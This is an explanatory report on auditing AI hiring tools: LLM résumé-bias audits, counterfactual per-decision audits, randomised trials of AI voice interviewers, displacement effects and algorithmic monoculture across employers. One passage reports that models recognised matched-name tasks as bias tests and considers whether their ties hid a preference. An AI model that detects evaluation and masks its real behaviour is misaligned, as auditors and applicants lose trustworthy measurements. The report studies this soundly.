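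More recent models did better in a smaller set of cases. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models had to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions or rank four candidates. None of 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Hiring ratings slightly favoured Black applicants, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale.

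### Why the audits disagree

Older audits add to the conflicting results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit by An and colleagues that used over 360,000 randomised résumés, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men but favoured Black women.

Model age can't fully explain the different results, since Vohra and Ravikiran tested Qwen3.5-397B, as did Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by about one point, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap for their five models combined. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles in each field, compared with Gao and colleagues' 6,006 postings, and so few profiles may not represent the range of jobs and applicants.

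The way a question is posed can create an apparent bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons in which language models judged pairs of résumés. When the models had to choose a winner, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, which would look like severe adverse impact but came from the order and format of the choices. Vohra and Ravikiran let models declare ties and still found that being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect they measured on the same task.

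Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications with different names, the models tied the applications every time, and 89% of their open-ended answers described the task as a fairness or bias test. But the models also tied identical applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. The researchers got more informative results by mixing applications of different quality, which the models rarely described as a test.

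Comparing two names can't show whether a model penalises one or rewards the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a résumé with no name. Some models scored named résumés lower than the nameless one, and others scored them higher. Including this extra version takes little work and can reveal a penalty that falls on both groups.

### Checking one decision at a time

A per-decision counterfactual audit involves changing a real applicant's application to try to find out, for example, whether she was denied an interview because of her sex. An average across thousands of invented applicants can't show this. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a version for applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to receive and sort applications.

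1. The auditor divides the information about a candidate into merit features, such as education, and protected features, such as sex, race and age, along with close stand-ins for them.
2. The system gives the candidate her ordinary score, s(x).
3. The auditor changes her protected features to those of the advantaged group, leaves her merit features alone, and gets a second score, s(x′).
4. The shift is Δ = s(x) − s(x′). A negative shift means that her protected features lowered her score.
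5. The auditor flags the decision if one score is high enough to advance and the other is not.
6. A simpler model estimates how many points each protected feature contributed, and human reviewers examine the flagged cases.

One rejected candidate in Barach's data scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 and advanced if the protected features had been changed. The explanation attributes 9.8 lost points to being female, 7.2 to being over forty and 4.5 to belonging to a racial minority. These add up to 21.5 points, although the full shift was about 38. The totals can differ because the explanation relies on a linear approximation of the real scorer, so the flag showing that the outcome would change is more dependable than the breakdown by feature.

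Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system, so he trained a model on US census records and treated an income above $50,000 as advancing in the hiring process. The protected features changed the outcome in 8.0% of decisions. In 0.9% of all decisions, the person was rejected but would have advanced without the influence of those features. Barach calculates that reviewers could find half of these people by checking the 1% of decisions with the largest shifts. Reviewers could find all of them by checking only the rejections flagged as changed by the protected features, which are 0.9% of decisions.

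Reversing every flagged decision raised women's impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449 and non-white people's from 0.386 to 0.582. Both remained below the conventional threshold of 0.8. Barach attributes this to merit features such as education and hours worked, which are correlated with sex and race.

The improvement also depends partly on rejecting more men. If 0.9% of decisions were harmful rejections, the other 7.1% that changed must have been for people who advanced but would have been rejected with the altered features. Reversing both kinds of decision would cut the share of people who advance from 12.8% to 6.6%. Working back from Barach's figures, men's rate would fall from about 18% to 8%, while women's would rise from 1.4% to 3.6%. Had the men's rate stayed at 18%, the ratio would have reached only about 0.2. These figures support Barach's recommendation to use human review instead of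 automatic correction.

Another test of applicant tracking software shows how much the result depends on the choice of threshold. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of them from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, ranked 100 invented candidates for each of five jobs in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). They then altered signals of sex, age, residence, language or disability and ranked the candidates again. Of 90 checks, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed.

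One check passes if no more than 5% of candidates move into or out of the top ten. The highest figure was 3.2%, but because each job had only ten shortlist places, this means that 16% of the people on the original shortlists lost their place. The figures also suggest that the researchers ranked the altered candidates only against one another. If so, a system that took the same number of points off every woman would leave the order unchanged, and only the check on average scores could reveal the penalty. Yashwant and colleagues warn against "threshold-shopping", where an auditor adjusts the pass marks after seeing the results.

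### Hard cases for matched tests

An employer might treat a distinctively Black name as a sign of a poorer background. Kline and colleagues tested for this by comparing contact rates for different first names within each race and sex, since family background varies among those names too, and found no significant differences. This makes class a less likely explanation, but employers might still associate all distinctively Black names with poverty. Which association is involved matters to someone trying to correct a model, though it may not matter to a rejected applicant.

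Names are also only one way to signal a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked models for medical, legal and salary advice, signalling race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit labels. The size and sometimes the direction of the racial gap depended on the signal. The study did not test hiring decisions, but its findings are a reason to describe a result based on names as an effect of names rather than of race in general.

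Some attributes can't be changed alone. An older applicant, for example, normally has a longer work history. Kline and colleagues found that signalling an age over forty reduced the contact rate by 0.6 percentage points, but all their applicants listed two or three previous jobs, so an employer might have wondered what a 58-year-old had done for the rest of her career. Listing more jobs would fill that gap but give her more experience than the younger applicant. Neither version isolates age completely, so it makes sense to test both and report the results separately.

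Karvonen and Marks faced a similar problem when they replaced a predominantly White university with a historically Black one. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black universities, but universities also differ in prestige. Removing names doesn't solve this, because a résumé can still reveal a candidate's background through the universities or languages it lists.

A test may use prompts that no employer uses. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as an HR manager and answer with one word, whereas a real product may use a detailed job description, scoring rules and several models. Karvonen and Marks's results show that such details can matter, although their prompts usually lacked detailed job descriptions. Vohra and Ravikiran found that having models submit decisions through software functions made no difference. An auditor should therefore use the employer's actual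 prompt and settings where possible, and repeat the test when they change.

A model that does well in another field still needs to be tested on hiring. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in areas from medicine to recruitment and found that low bias in one area didn't reliably predict low bias in another.

To measure how a biased score affects applicants, an evaluator needs to know how recruiters use it, since a score that nobody acts on does no harm. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI advice and followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. If recruiters followed a model in 90% of cases and ignored names in the rest, a three-point gap in its recommendations would become a 2.7-point gap in interviews. But if a recruiter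 read only the top 20 applications, a small difference in score could decide whether anyone reads a person's application.

### What different levels of access allow

What an auditor can establish depends on access to the system.

| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment records | Whether groups fared differently in actual use | Whether a protected attribute caused the difference |
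| Queries to the model | Whether changing an attribute changes the output | What recruiters did with the output |
| Public interface only | Whether the employer's whole process treats matched applicants differently | Which person or program caused the difference |

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at minimum be able to submit queries of their choice. Queries produce evidence about the system itself, work before deployment and don't require the vendor to reveal its code. They can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. For a hiring screen, combining queries with records is probably best, because the auditor can then alter real applications and compare the new scores with what happened to the applicants.

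Access to a model's internal workings can also help to fix a problem. Karvonen and Marks identified patterns of internal activity associated with race and gender and neutralised them, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points in their tests. They could do this only with models whose internals they could access.

Testing through the public interface doesn't require the employer's cooperation, but changes to the interface can disrupt it. Kline and colleagues had to drop some companies from later rounds because their job portals had new technical barriers. The experiment measured first contact with entry-level applicants, so it could have missed discrimination at interviews or against more experienced people.

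Even with good access, an auditor has to decide what counts as passing. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in law. If the auditor presumes that a system is fair, the system passes if a test finds no significant gap, even if the test was too small to detect one. If the vendor has to prove fairness, the data must rule out any gap above a stated size. Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking tests found no significant racial gap in hiring, lending or triage, but only the hiring test could rule out a penalty of 0.067 places for Black applicants. The models would pass all three tests under the first rule but only the hiring test under the second.

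## Randomised trials of AI in recruitment

A randomised trial in a live hiring process can show whether applicants end up better or worse off because an employer uses a hiring tool. Bias audits and matched tests examine the tool's decisions but don't show this effect. In a trial, the employer randomly assigns real applicants to go through the process with or without the tool, and researchers compare how many in each group get an offer, start work and stay.

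### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a randomised trial with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company owned by the outsourcing group Teleperformance. PSG was hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month. Between 7 March and 7 June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. A computer randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

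The AI interviewer was a voice agent, software that holds a spoken conversation. It spoke to applicants by phone, told them at once that it was an AI, and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer. The trial therefore measures the effect of using AI to conduct interviews while humans still decide whom to hire.

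| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

All three differences are statistically significant. In absolute terms, about one more applicant in every hundred received an offer. The percentages include everyone assigned to each group, even people whose interviews went wrong. In the AI interview transcripts, 5% of applicants refused to continue talking to an AI, and the agent malfunctioned in 7% of interviews.

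These figures come from the 2025 version of the paper. In the revised *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report a 12% rise in offers, and they add that hired workers' productivity did not decline. According to Zhao and Wei, the revision puts the increase in one-month retention at 18% instead of 17%. Zhao and Wei also point out that only some hires had performance records, so the productivity finding has less support than the others.

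The reason the AI group received more offers is less clear. Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI collected more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 standard topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters also ended 25% of their interviews because the applicant failed a requirement, while the AI ended 7% of its interviews for that reason. But the paper's sample sizes imply that the researchers had transcripts for about 68% of applications in the AI group and only 14% in the human group, so the interviews they compared may not be typical.

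Recruiters may also have been more lenient towards people they hadn't interviewed themselves. Among applicants who came to a recruitment centre, recruiters gave the lowest interview score to 15% of those in the AI group and 28% of those in the human group. If leniency were the whole explanation, we would expect more of the AI group's hires to leave quickly, but 60% of people in the AI group who accepted an offer were still employed after a month, compared with 57% in the human group.

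Some applicants also waited longer for an offer when the AI interviewed them. Among people who applied remotely and eventually started work, the median time from first interview contact to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a recruiter. Recruiters apparently took longer to review interviews they had not conducted.

### What applicants reported and chose

PSG invited 19,200 applicants to complete a survey, and 14% did. The AI and human groups were about equally willing to recommend the company, with average ratings of 8.97 and 8.84 out of 10, and gave similar ratings for fairness. The AI group found the interview less natural.

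In the AI group, 3.3% of respondents reported gender discrimination by the interviewer, compared with 6.0% in the human group. This difference is encouraging but rests on just 62 reports in the AI group and 22 in the human group. The AI group had three times as many members as the human group but gave about five times as many answers to this question, so different kinds of people may have responded. Applicants can also notice an offensive question more easily than they can notice a recruiter marking them down later because of their sex.

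Of the applicants who had a choice and made one, 78% chose the AI. That is good evidence that most of them didn't mind talking to it, but the choice also affected how soon they could be interviewed. The booking page offered an AI call whenever it suited the applicant and a human call when a recruiter was available. If applicants didn't choose in time, the AI agent phoned them to ask which they wanted. Among remote applicants, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who came to a centre. Applicants who chose the AI also had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter, so comparing the two groups' job offers would not show the effect of the interviewer.

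In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. A bank hiring a handful of senior lawyers can learn little from this trial.

### The plan and the published results

Researchers preregister a trial by recording their plan before they have the results, which makes it harder to report only the outcomes that turned out well. In their plan, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel expected about 27,000 applications but allowed for many more.

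| Planned outcome | What the 2025 version reports |
|---|---|
| Whether the applicant completed the interview | A classification of transcripts into ten types of interview |
| Whether the applicant received an offer | As planned |
| Whether the applicant accepted an offer | 92.1% accepted in the AI group and 93.6% in the human group, not a significant difference |
| Recruiter's score and comment | Mainly for applicants who came to a centre |
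| Time to interview and to final decision | For remote applicants who started work |
| Whether the applicant started the job | As planned |
| Whether the worker stayed, with no period stated | Whether the worker stayed for a month |
| Eight features of the transcripts | Six of them, with replacements for the other two |

The main results match the plan. Jabarian and Henkel chose the one-month period later, but PSG already used it to judge its hires, so there is little reason for suspicion. The missing completion rate matters more, because it would have shown whether the AI put applicants off before or during the interview. The classification covers only applications with a transcript. The plan also didn't mention productivity or test scores, so findings on these are more exploratory. The paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the trial.

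### When most applicants don't finish

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Better Together*) reports two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers also work. The platform's AI interview takes 30 to 40 minutes and produces a report on the candidate's skills. In both experiments, recruiters drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager interviewed the shortlisted candidates and passed or failed each one without knowing whether the recruiter had seen an AI report.

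In one experiment, researchers advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview. They then randomly assigned the 1,108 who completed it either to recruiters who saw the AI report or to recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The estimated difference is 17.5 percentage points, but with only 140 finalists, the true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points.

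The other experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for one junior engineering job. The researchers assigned 25,536 of them to a process that began with an AI interview, which only 25% completed. The other 8,957 went straight to a recruiter. Each process produced a shortlist of 35, from which 19 people (54%) passed with the AI interview and 12 (34%) passed without it. If the process made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 15% of the time. Adjusting for candidates' characteristics raises the estimated gap from 20 to 26 points and makes it statistically significant.

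In this second experiment, recruiters using the AI process in effect considered only applicants who had finished the interview, while the other recruiters could consider everyone. This is a case of selective completion, in which the people who finish a step differ from those who drop out. Comparing finishers with a complete group therefore mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of who stayed.

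Suppose half of a job's applicants badly want it and would pass the final interview 50% of the time, while the rest would pass 20% of the time. If a recruiter shortlists applicants at random, 35% will pass. If only the keen half complete an AI interview and the recruiter shortlists at random from them, 50% will pass. The pass rate rises by 15 points without anyone reading an AI report, and any tedious 40-minute task might have had the same effect.

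There is some evidence that motivation mattered at micro1. Five months later, 21% of people who completed the AI interview but failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of people who didn't complete it. Aka and colleagues take this as a sign that those who completed the interview were searching harder for work. Résumé scores, education, experience and sex together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Some dropouts may have had another offer or disliked the idea of an AI assessing them.

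Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied this deterrence in a field experiment, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, the experiment involved about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs, and requiring a recorded interview that an AI would assess cut the share who continued by about 53%. The effect was concentrated among women and the best-qualified applicants. An employer that looked only at the people who completed the interview would not see which applicants it had lost.

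The usual remedy is to compare everyone assigned to each process, including the dropouts, as Jabarian and Henkel did for job offers. This doesn't work for the second micro1 experiment, because the AI process had almost three times as many applicants for the same 35 places, so their chances were bound to be lower. Of all the applicants assigned to the AI process, 0.07% passed the final interview, compared with 0.13% of those assigned to the ordinary process. The experiment provides some evidence about the quality of an employer's shortlist, but doesn't show whether an AI interview would improve an applicant's chances.

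The first experiment randomised people only after they had completed the interview. This avoids selective completion, but the result applies only to the quarter of applicants who were willing to do the interview.

The effect on applicants' time is clearer. In the second experiment, about 6,400 people spent a total of 4,170 hours on AI interviews, and Aka and colleagues estimate that the interviews reduced recruiters' work from 160 hours to 82. Applicants therefore spent about 53 hours for every hour recruiters saved.

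### Gains at other applicants' expense

Displacement occurs when one person's gain reduces another person's chances. It can make a trial misleading even if nobody drops out.

Suppose a thousand applicants compete for 100 jobs, and an AI interviews a randomly chosen half of them while recruiters interview the rest. The AI's half gets 56 jobs and the other half gets 44. The measured gain is 27% (56/44 = 1.27), but the employer has still hired only 100 people. If recruiters had interviewed everyone, each half would have got about 50 jobs, so the AI's half has gained six jobs, or 12%, and the other half has lost six. The 27% figure counts these six jobs twice, because they raise one group's total and lower the total it is compared with. If the employer then uses the AI for everyone, nobody has an advantage, and 10% of applicants still get a job.

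When applicants compete with each other, the control group shows what happens to people who lack the tool while others have it. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if nobody had the tool, which is what a control group is supposed to show.

Whether this affects the PSG trial depends on how fixed the number of offers was. Jabarian and Henkel write that recruiters judged each applicant against a quality bar, and that clients supplied a continuous stream of vacancies. If so, an offer to one applicant would not take an offer away from another. But PSG's sites also had general monthly hiring targets, and recruiters could make an offer only if there was a suitable opening.

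In the extreme case, the total number of offers was fixed, so any extra offers to the AI group came at the human group's expense. Leaving aside the group that had a choice, the published figures give 5,083 offers for 53,660 applications, a rate of 9.47%. With a fixed total, both groups would have had this rate without the AI. The AI group's 9.73% would then be a gain of about 3%, and the human group's 8.70% a loss of about 8%. PSG's constant need for staff makes this extreme unlikely, but the trial can't show where the true gain lies between 3% and 12%, because PSG kept the shares assigned to each group the same throughout. Displacement could also reach people outside the trial, since many applicants in this industry apply to several recruitment companies that compete to fill similar jobs.

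### Randomising whole labour markets

An evaluator can test for displacement by varying how many people in a labour market get the tool. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this with a job-placement service for young, educated jobseekers in France (*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, 2013).

1. They took 235 labour markets, such as cities, and randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers who would be offered help in each: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.
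2. Within each market, they drew lots to decide which individuals would make up that share.
3. They compared people who were offered help with people in the same market who were not.
4. They could also compare people without help in markets where others had it with people in markets where nobody did. If the people competing against the programme do worse, it has displaced them.

After eight months, jobseekers assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have found a stable job. But the gains didn't last. They also seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible jobseekers who got no help, especially in weak labour markets and where participants competed mainly with other educated workers. Overall, Crépon and colleagues found very little net benefit. An ordinary trial in one city would have missed much of the loss to other jobseekers.

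The same design could resolve the example of the thousand applicants, because the result of 56 and 44 fits two very different situations.

| Share of applicants interviewed by AI | Total hired if the number of jobs is fixed | Total hired if employers hire everyone above a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 88 |
| 50% | 100 (56 + 44) | 100 (56 + 44) |
| 100% | 100 | 112 |

In the right-hand column, the AI helps more people show that they meet the standard, and employers create or fill more posts as a result. The 27% gain is then real for everyone. A trial that assigns half the applicants to each interviewer produces only the middle row, so it can't distinguish the two columns. An evaluator needs markets where nobody has an AI interview, markets where everybody does, or ideally both.

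A trial that compares job markets takes far more cooperation than an ordinary trial. PSG had 26 recruitment sites in 19 cities, which would give an evaluator few markets to compare, and one company can't control how its rivals interview. The markets also have to be reasonably separate. If people in Manila and Cebu compete for the same remote jobs, an AI interview in one city could displace applicants in the other and spoil the comparison.

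### Which results survive the objection

Displacement doesn't weaken the findings on interview ratings, refusals and technical failures, because one applicant's comfortable interview doesn't make another's less comfortable. Those findings are still limited by the survey and transcripts they come from.

The increases in offers and job starts are real differences between two groups at PSG, but they don't show that total employment would rise by 12% or 18% if every employer adopted AI interviewers.

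If AI helps recruiters find people who suit the work, fewer new hires will leave within weeks, which can be a real improvement even when the number of jobs is fixed. In the AI group, 60% of hires stayed for a month, compared with 57% in the other group. This suggests some improvement, but the comparison covers only people who accepted offers, and the interviewer influenced who received one. A month is also a short time in a job. When more people stay, the employer has fewer vacancies to offer the next applicants.

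Each hiring process at micro1 had a fixed number of shortlist places, so anyone who got onto a shortlist because of an AI report took someone else's place. The first experiment still supports the claim that the reports helped recruiters choose people who would pass the final interview. Aka and colleagues also ranked candidates by résumé score and again by AI score. The third who benefited most from the AI ranking had an average of 2.7 years' experience, compared with 5.6 years for the third who benefited least. The AI interview may help people starting their careers get shortlisted despite a thin résumé, but at least some of the places they gain would otherwise have gone to more experienced candidates.

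## Rejection by many employers that use the same screening vendor

A trial at one company shows how applicants fare there, but most people apply to several. If those companies buy their screening software from the same vendor, someone who scores badly at one may score badly at all of them.

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Systemic rejection* means that an applicant is rejected from every position they applied for. Either can occur without the other. Ten recruiters who all dislike career gaps can reject the same person without using any software, and employers that share a screen but badly need staff may interview people it rejects. Systemic rejection also isn't proof of a mistake, since someone without a licence who applies for ten lorry-driving jobs should expect ten rejections.

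An audit of one employer can't detect whether the same people are being rejected everywhere. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to ten banks, and each bank's software recommends 500 of them. If the banks' decisions are independent, about one of the 1,000 people is rejected by all ten (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). If the banks share one model, 500 people are rejected by all ten. Each bank's own records show 1,000 applications and 500 recommendations in both cases, and the impact ratios can be identical too. Pooling the banks' data, as New York allows, doesn't help if the auditor only counts recommendations by group. The auditor has to follow individuals from one employer to the next, and often only the vendor can do that.

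### One vendor, 156 employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained such data from pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Most of the employers were in North America, and about half had annual revenues above $5 billion.

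The screen works as follows.

1. The employer sends applicants to the pymetrics website, where they play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. Twelve of the games are the same for every position.
2. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from the play of random people in its database.
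3. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it recommends 58.2% of applications and not the other 41.8%.
4. The employer decides whom to interview or hire, and usually rejects people the model didn't recommend.

If an applicant applies for another pymetrics-screened position within 330 days, pymetrics reuses the results of the earlier games instead of letting the applicant play again. A second employer's model may weigh those results differently, but 42 models were each used by more than one employer.

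Under the researchers' agreement with pymetrics, the company could review a draft for 30 days and remove confidential business information, but it couldn't veto or edit the findings. The researchers also couldn't share the data and had to delete it when their access ended on 31 December 2025, so anyone who wants to check the results needs a new agreement with pymetrics.

### Racial disparities position by position

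Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact when they assessed each job separately, as US guidelines do. It did not appear when they combined all jobs. In the combined data, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.8. No other racial group fell below the threshold either.

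| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so the researchers applied a correction that should limit them to about 5% of flagged positions, or roughly four of the 82. Without the correction, they would have flagged 136 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants.

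The 25.9% includes every application that Black applicants sent to those 82 positions, many of which the models recommended, so it isn't the share that failed because of race. If these models had recommended Black applicants as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded, or about 7.5% of all the applications that Black applicants sent. The disparities arose even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model and the games include no questions about race.

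Adverse impact would matter just as much if all 156 employers had used different vendors, but a shared vendor adds the risk that the same person will repeatedly fail the screening.

### How often one person fails everywhere

Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them (about 21) were not recommended for any. If the ten decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 0.016% of these applicants (0.418¹⁰) would be rejected for all ten, which is fewer than one person.

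The calculation is too simple, however, because some positions reject far more people than others. Suppose half of the applicants apply only to positions that reject 60% of people, and the other half only to positions that reject 23.6%. The average is still 41.8%, but about 0.3% of applicants would now get ten independent rejections, nearly 20 times as many. Bommasani and colleagues therefore use a baseline that takes account of where each person applied:

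baseline for one applicant = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the selection rates of the k positions the person applied to. The average over all applicants is the share we would expect to fail at every position they applied to if decisions were independent across positions and everyone who applied to a position had the same chance of being selected. The observed share was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

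As a check, the researchers applied the same method to the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues sent to 108 large companies. The baseline fitted those data well, and the remaining differences were no larger than chance would produce.

| Applications sent | pymetrics: no recommendation | Simple calculation at 41.8% | Kline experiment: no contact from any employer | Baseline for the Kline experiment |
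|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3.1% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.016% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

The comparison is too weak to support Bommasani and colleagues' suggestion that linked rejections may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening. The fictitious applicants had randomised qualifications, so none of them was a much weaker candidate everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues also had to identify "the same applicant" at several companies by grouping applications that shared features such as a first name and an age category. Real applicants differ in lasting ways, and for that reason alone ten independent recruiters would all reject some of them. People who find work early also stop applying, so weak candidates are probably overrepresented among those who reach ten applications.

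The data show that this vendor's models rejected the same people far more often than independent decisions would have, but can't show how many of the 21 people would have fared better with ten separate recruiters.

### Would applying more widely help?

Because software can score people for jobs they never applied for, the researchers could test whether applicants had been rejected because they applied to the wrong places. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics score them with 495 models, which produced usable results for 939. All 939 got recommendations, and the applicant with the fewest got them from 52 models, or about 11%.

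Real applicants don't apply for 495 jobs in different countries and industries, so the researchers also tried a more realistic version. For each person, they took the models that had screened that person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with them. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew a fixed number of models at random from each person's set. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

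These are averages, and the least successful applicants need to send far more applications. If only 52 of the 495 models would recommend an applicant, and that person applied to 25 of the 495 at random, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the 25 would recommend them. A recommendation also gives an applicant only a chance of an interview.

### What the data leave open

The study treats "not recommended" as a rejection. This is reasonable when a position attracts an average of 2,404 applications, but the researchers couldn't see what employers did next, and some clients received finer grades than a yes or no. The assumption greatly affects the results for people with many applications. The paper cites earlier research on smaller pools in which recruiters shortlisted 18–31% of applicants ranked in the bottom half. If each employer had an independent 18% chance of shortlisting someone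 the model hadn't recommended, only about 14% of the people with ten "not recommended" results would have missed every shortlist (0.82¹⁰), and the 4% would shrink to about 0.5%.

About 60% of applicants didn't state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount adverse impact, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated their race. They had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they couldn't test whether the games predict performance or whether the people rejected everywhere were unsuitable. They also don't know who found work through employers outside the data.

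The data are also at least four years old and describe games, while newer tools use language models and agents, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of the work. A wide choice of language models reduced the problem but did not solve it in a simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Independent decisions would have left out only 0.3% (0.75²⁰), and a single shared model would have left out 75%.

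Some of that 20% is justified, because a few résumés suit no employer and every employer in the simulation was filling the same job. But the models also made similar mistakes. On multiple-choice tests, the more accurate two models were, the more often they chose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. So an employer that switches vendors may not give rejected applicants a new chance, and a regulator that counts vendors will underestimate how similar the vendors' decisions are.

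### Does rejection everywhere wrong anyone?

In 2012 a college student named Kyle Behm applied for a job at Kroger, an American supermarket chain, and failed a test made by the software company Kronos. According to BloombergQuint's *Personality Tests Are Failing American Workers* (2018), he learned that he had failed only because a friend worked there. He recognised some of the questions from a mental health assessment he had taken during treatment for bipolar disorder. His father, a lawyer, had him apply to six more companies. The newspaper report *Are workplace personality tests fair?* says Behm later accused all seven companies of using personality tests to discriminate against people with mental illness.

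In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) use his case to introduce an objection they associate with Kathleen Creel, Deborah Hellman and several co-authors. The objection can be put in five steps.

1. Work is so important that losing access to many jobs is much worse for a person than losing one.
2. When many employers use the same algorithm, the people it rejects lose access to many jobs at once.
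3. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification.
4. An algorithm that misjudges someone provides no such justification, and employers could cheaply avoid repeating its mistakes.
5. So the system wrongs the people it misjudges.

This doesn't require any single rejection to be wrong. Suppose a woman scores badly in the assessment games because her laptop is slow. If one bank rejects her for that, she has had bad luck, and in Creel and Hellman's view an employer has no general duty to choose its staff sensibly. But if every employer she tries reuses the same results for 11 months, she is shut out of all of them for that time. Unlike Behm's, her complaint doesn't depend on discrimination law. His would have had some force even if Kroger had been the only company to use the test.

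Creel's preferred remedy is for each employer to add some randomness to its screening. Several models may be about equally accurate overall but misjudge different people, so an employer could choose among them at random for each application. The woman with the slow laptop would then pass some employers' screening.

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the second step. If employers hire one after another from a shared ranking, the runner-up for the first job gets the second, so rejection by one employer doesn't mean rejection by all. And if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too. They check this with three candidates and two vacancies. There are six possible shared rankings, and each candidate comes last, and so gets no job, in two of them. With separate rankings there are 36 combinations, and each candidate gets no job in 12, so the chance of having no job is one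 in three either way.

On this view, ending a monoculture would only move exclusion to other people. The woman with the slow laptop would get a job that someone else would otherwise have had. This displacement wouldn't happen if employers hired everyone above a fixed standard. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect that variety would substantially reduce unemployment.

In later work, Creel partly anticipates the reply. She draws on contractualism, the theory that a rule is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it, and argues that excluded people have grounds to reject a monoculture only if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to other people. She counts people as excluded if no human considers their application. Employers can reduce that kind of exclusion without creating jobs, because more people can have at least one application read by a human. Hedden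 and Raghavan answer that having an application read is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job and may never learn that it was read. They are probably right about most applicants, though an interview can provide practice.

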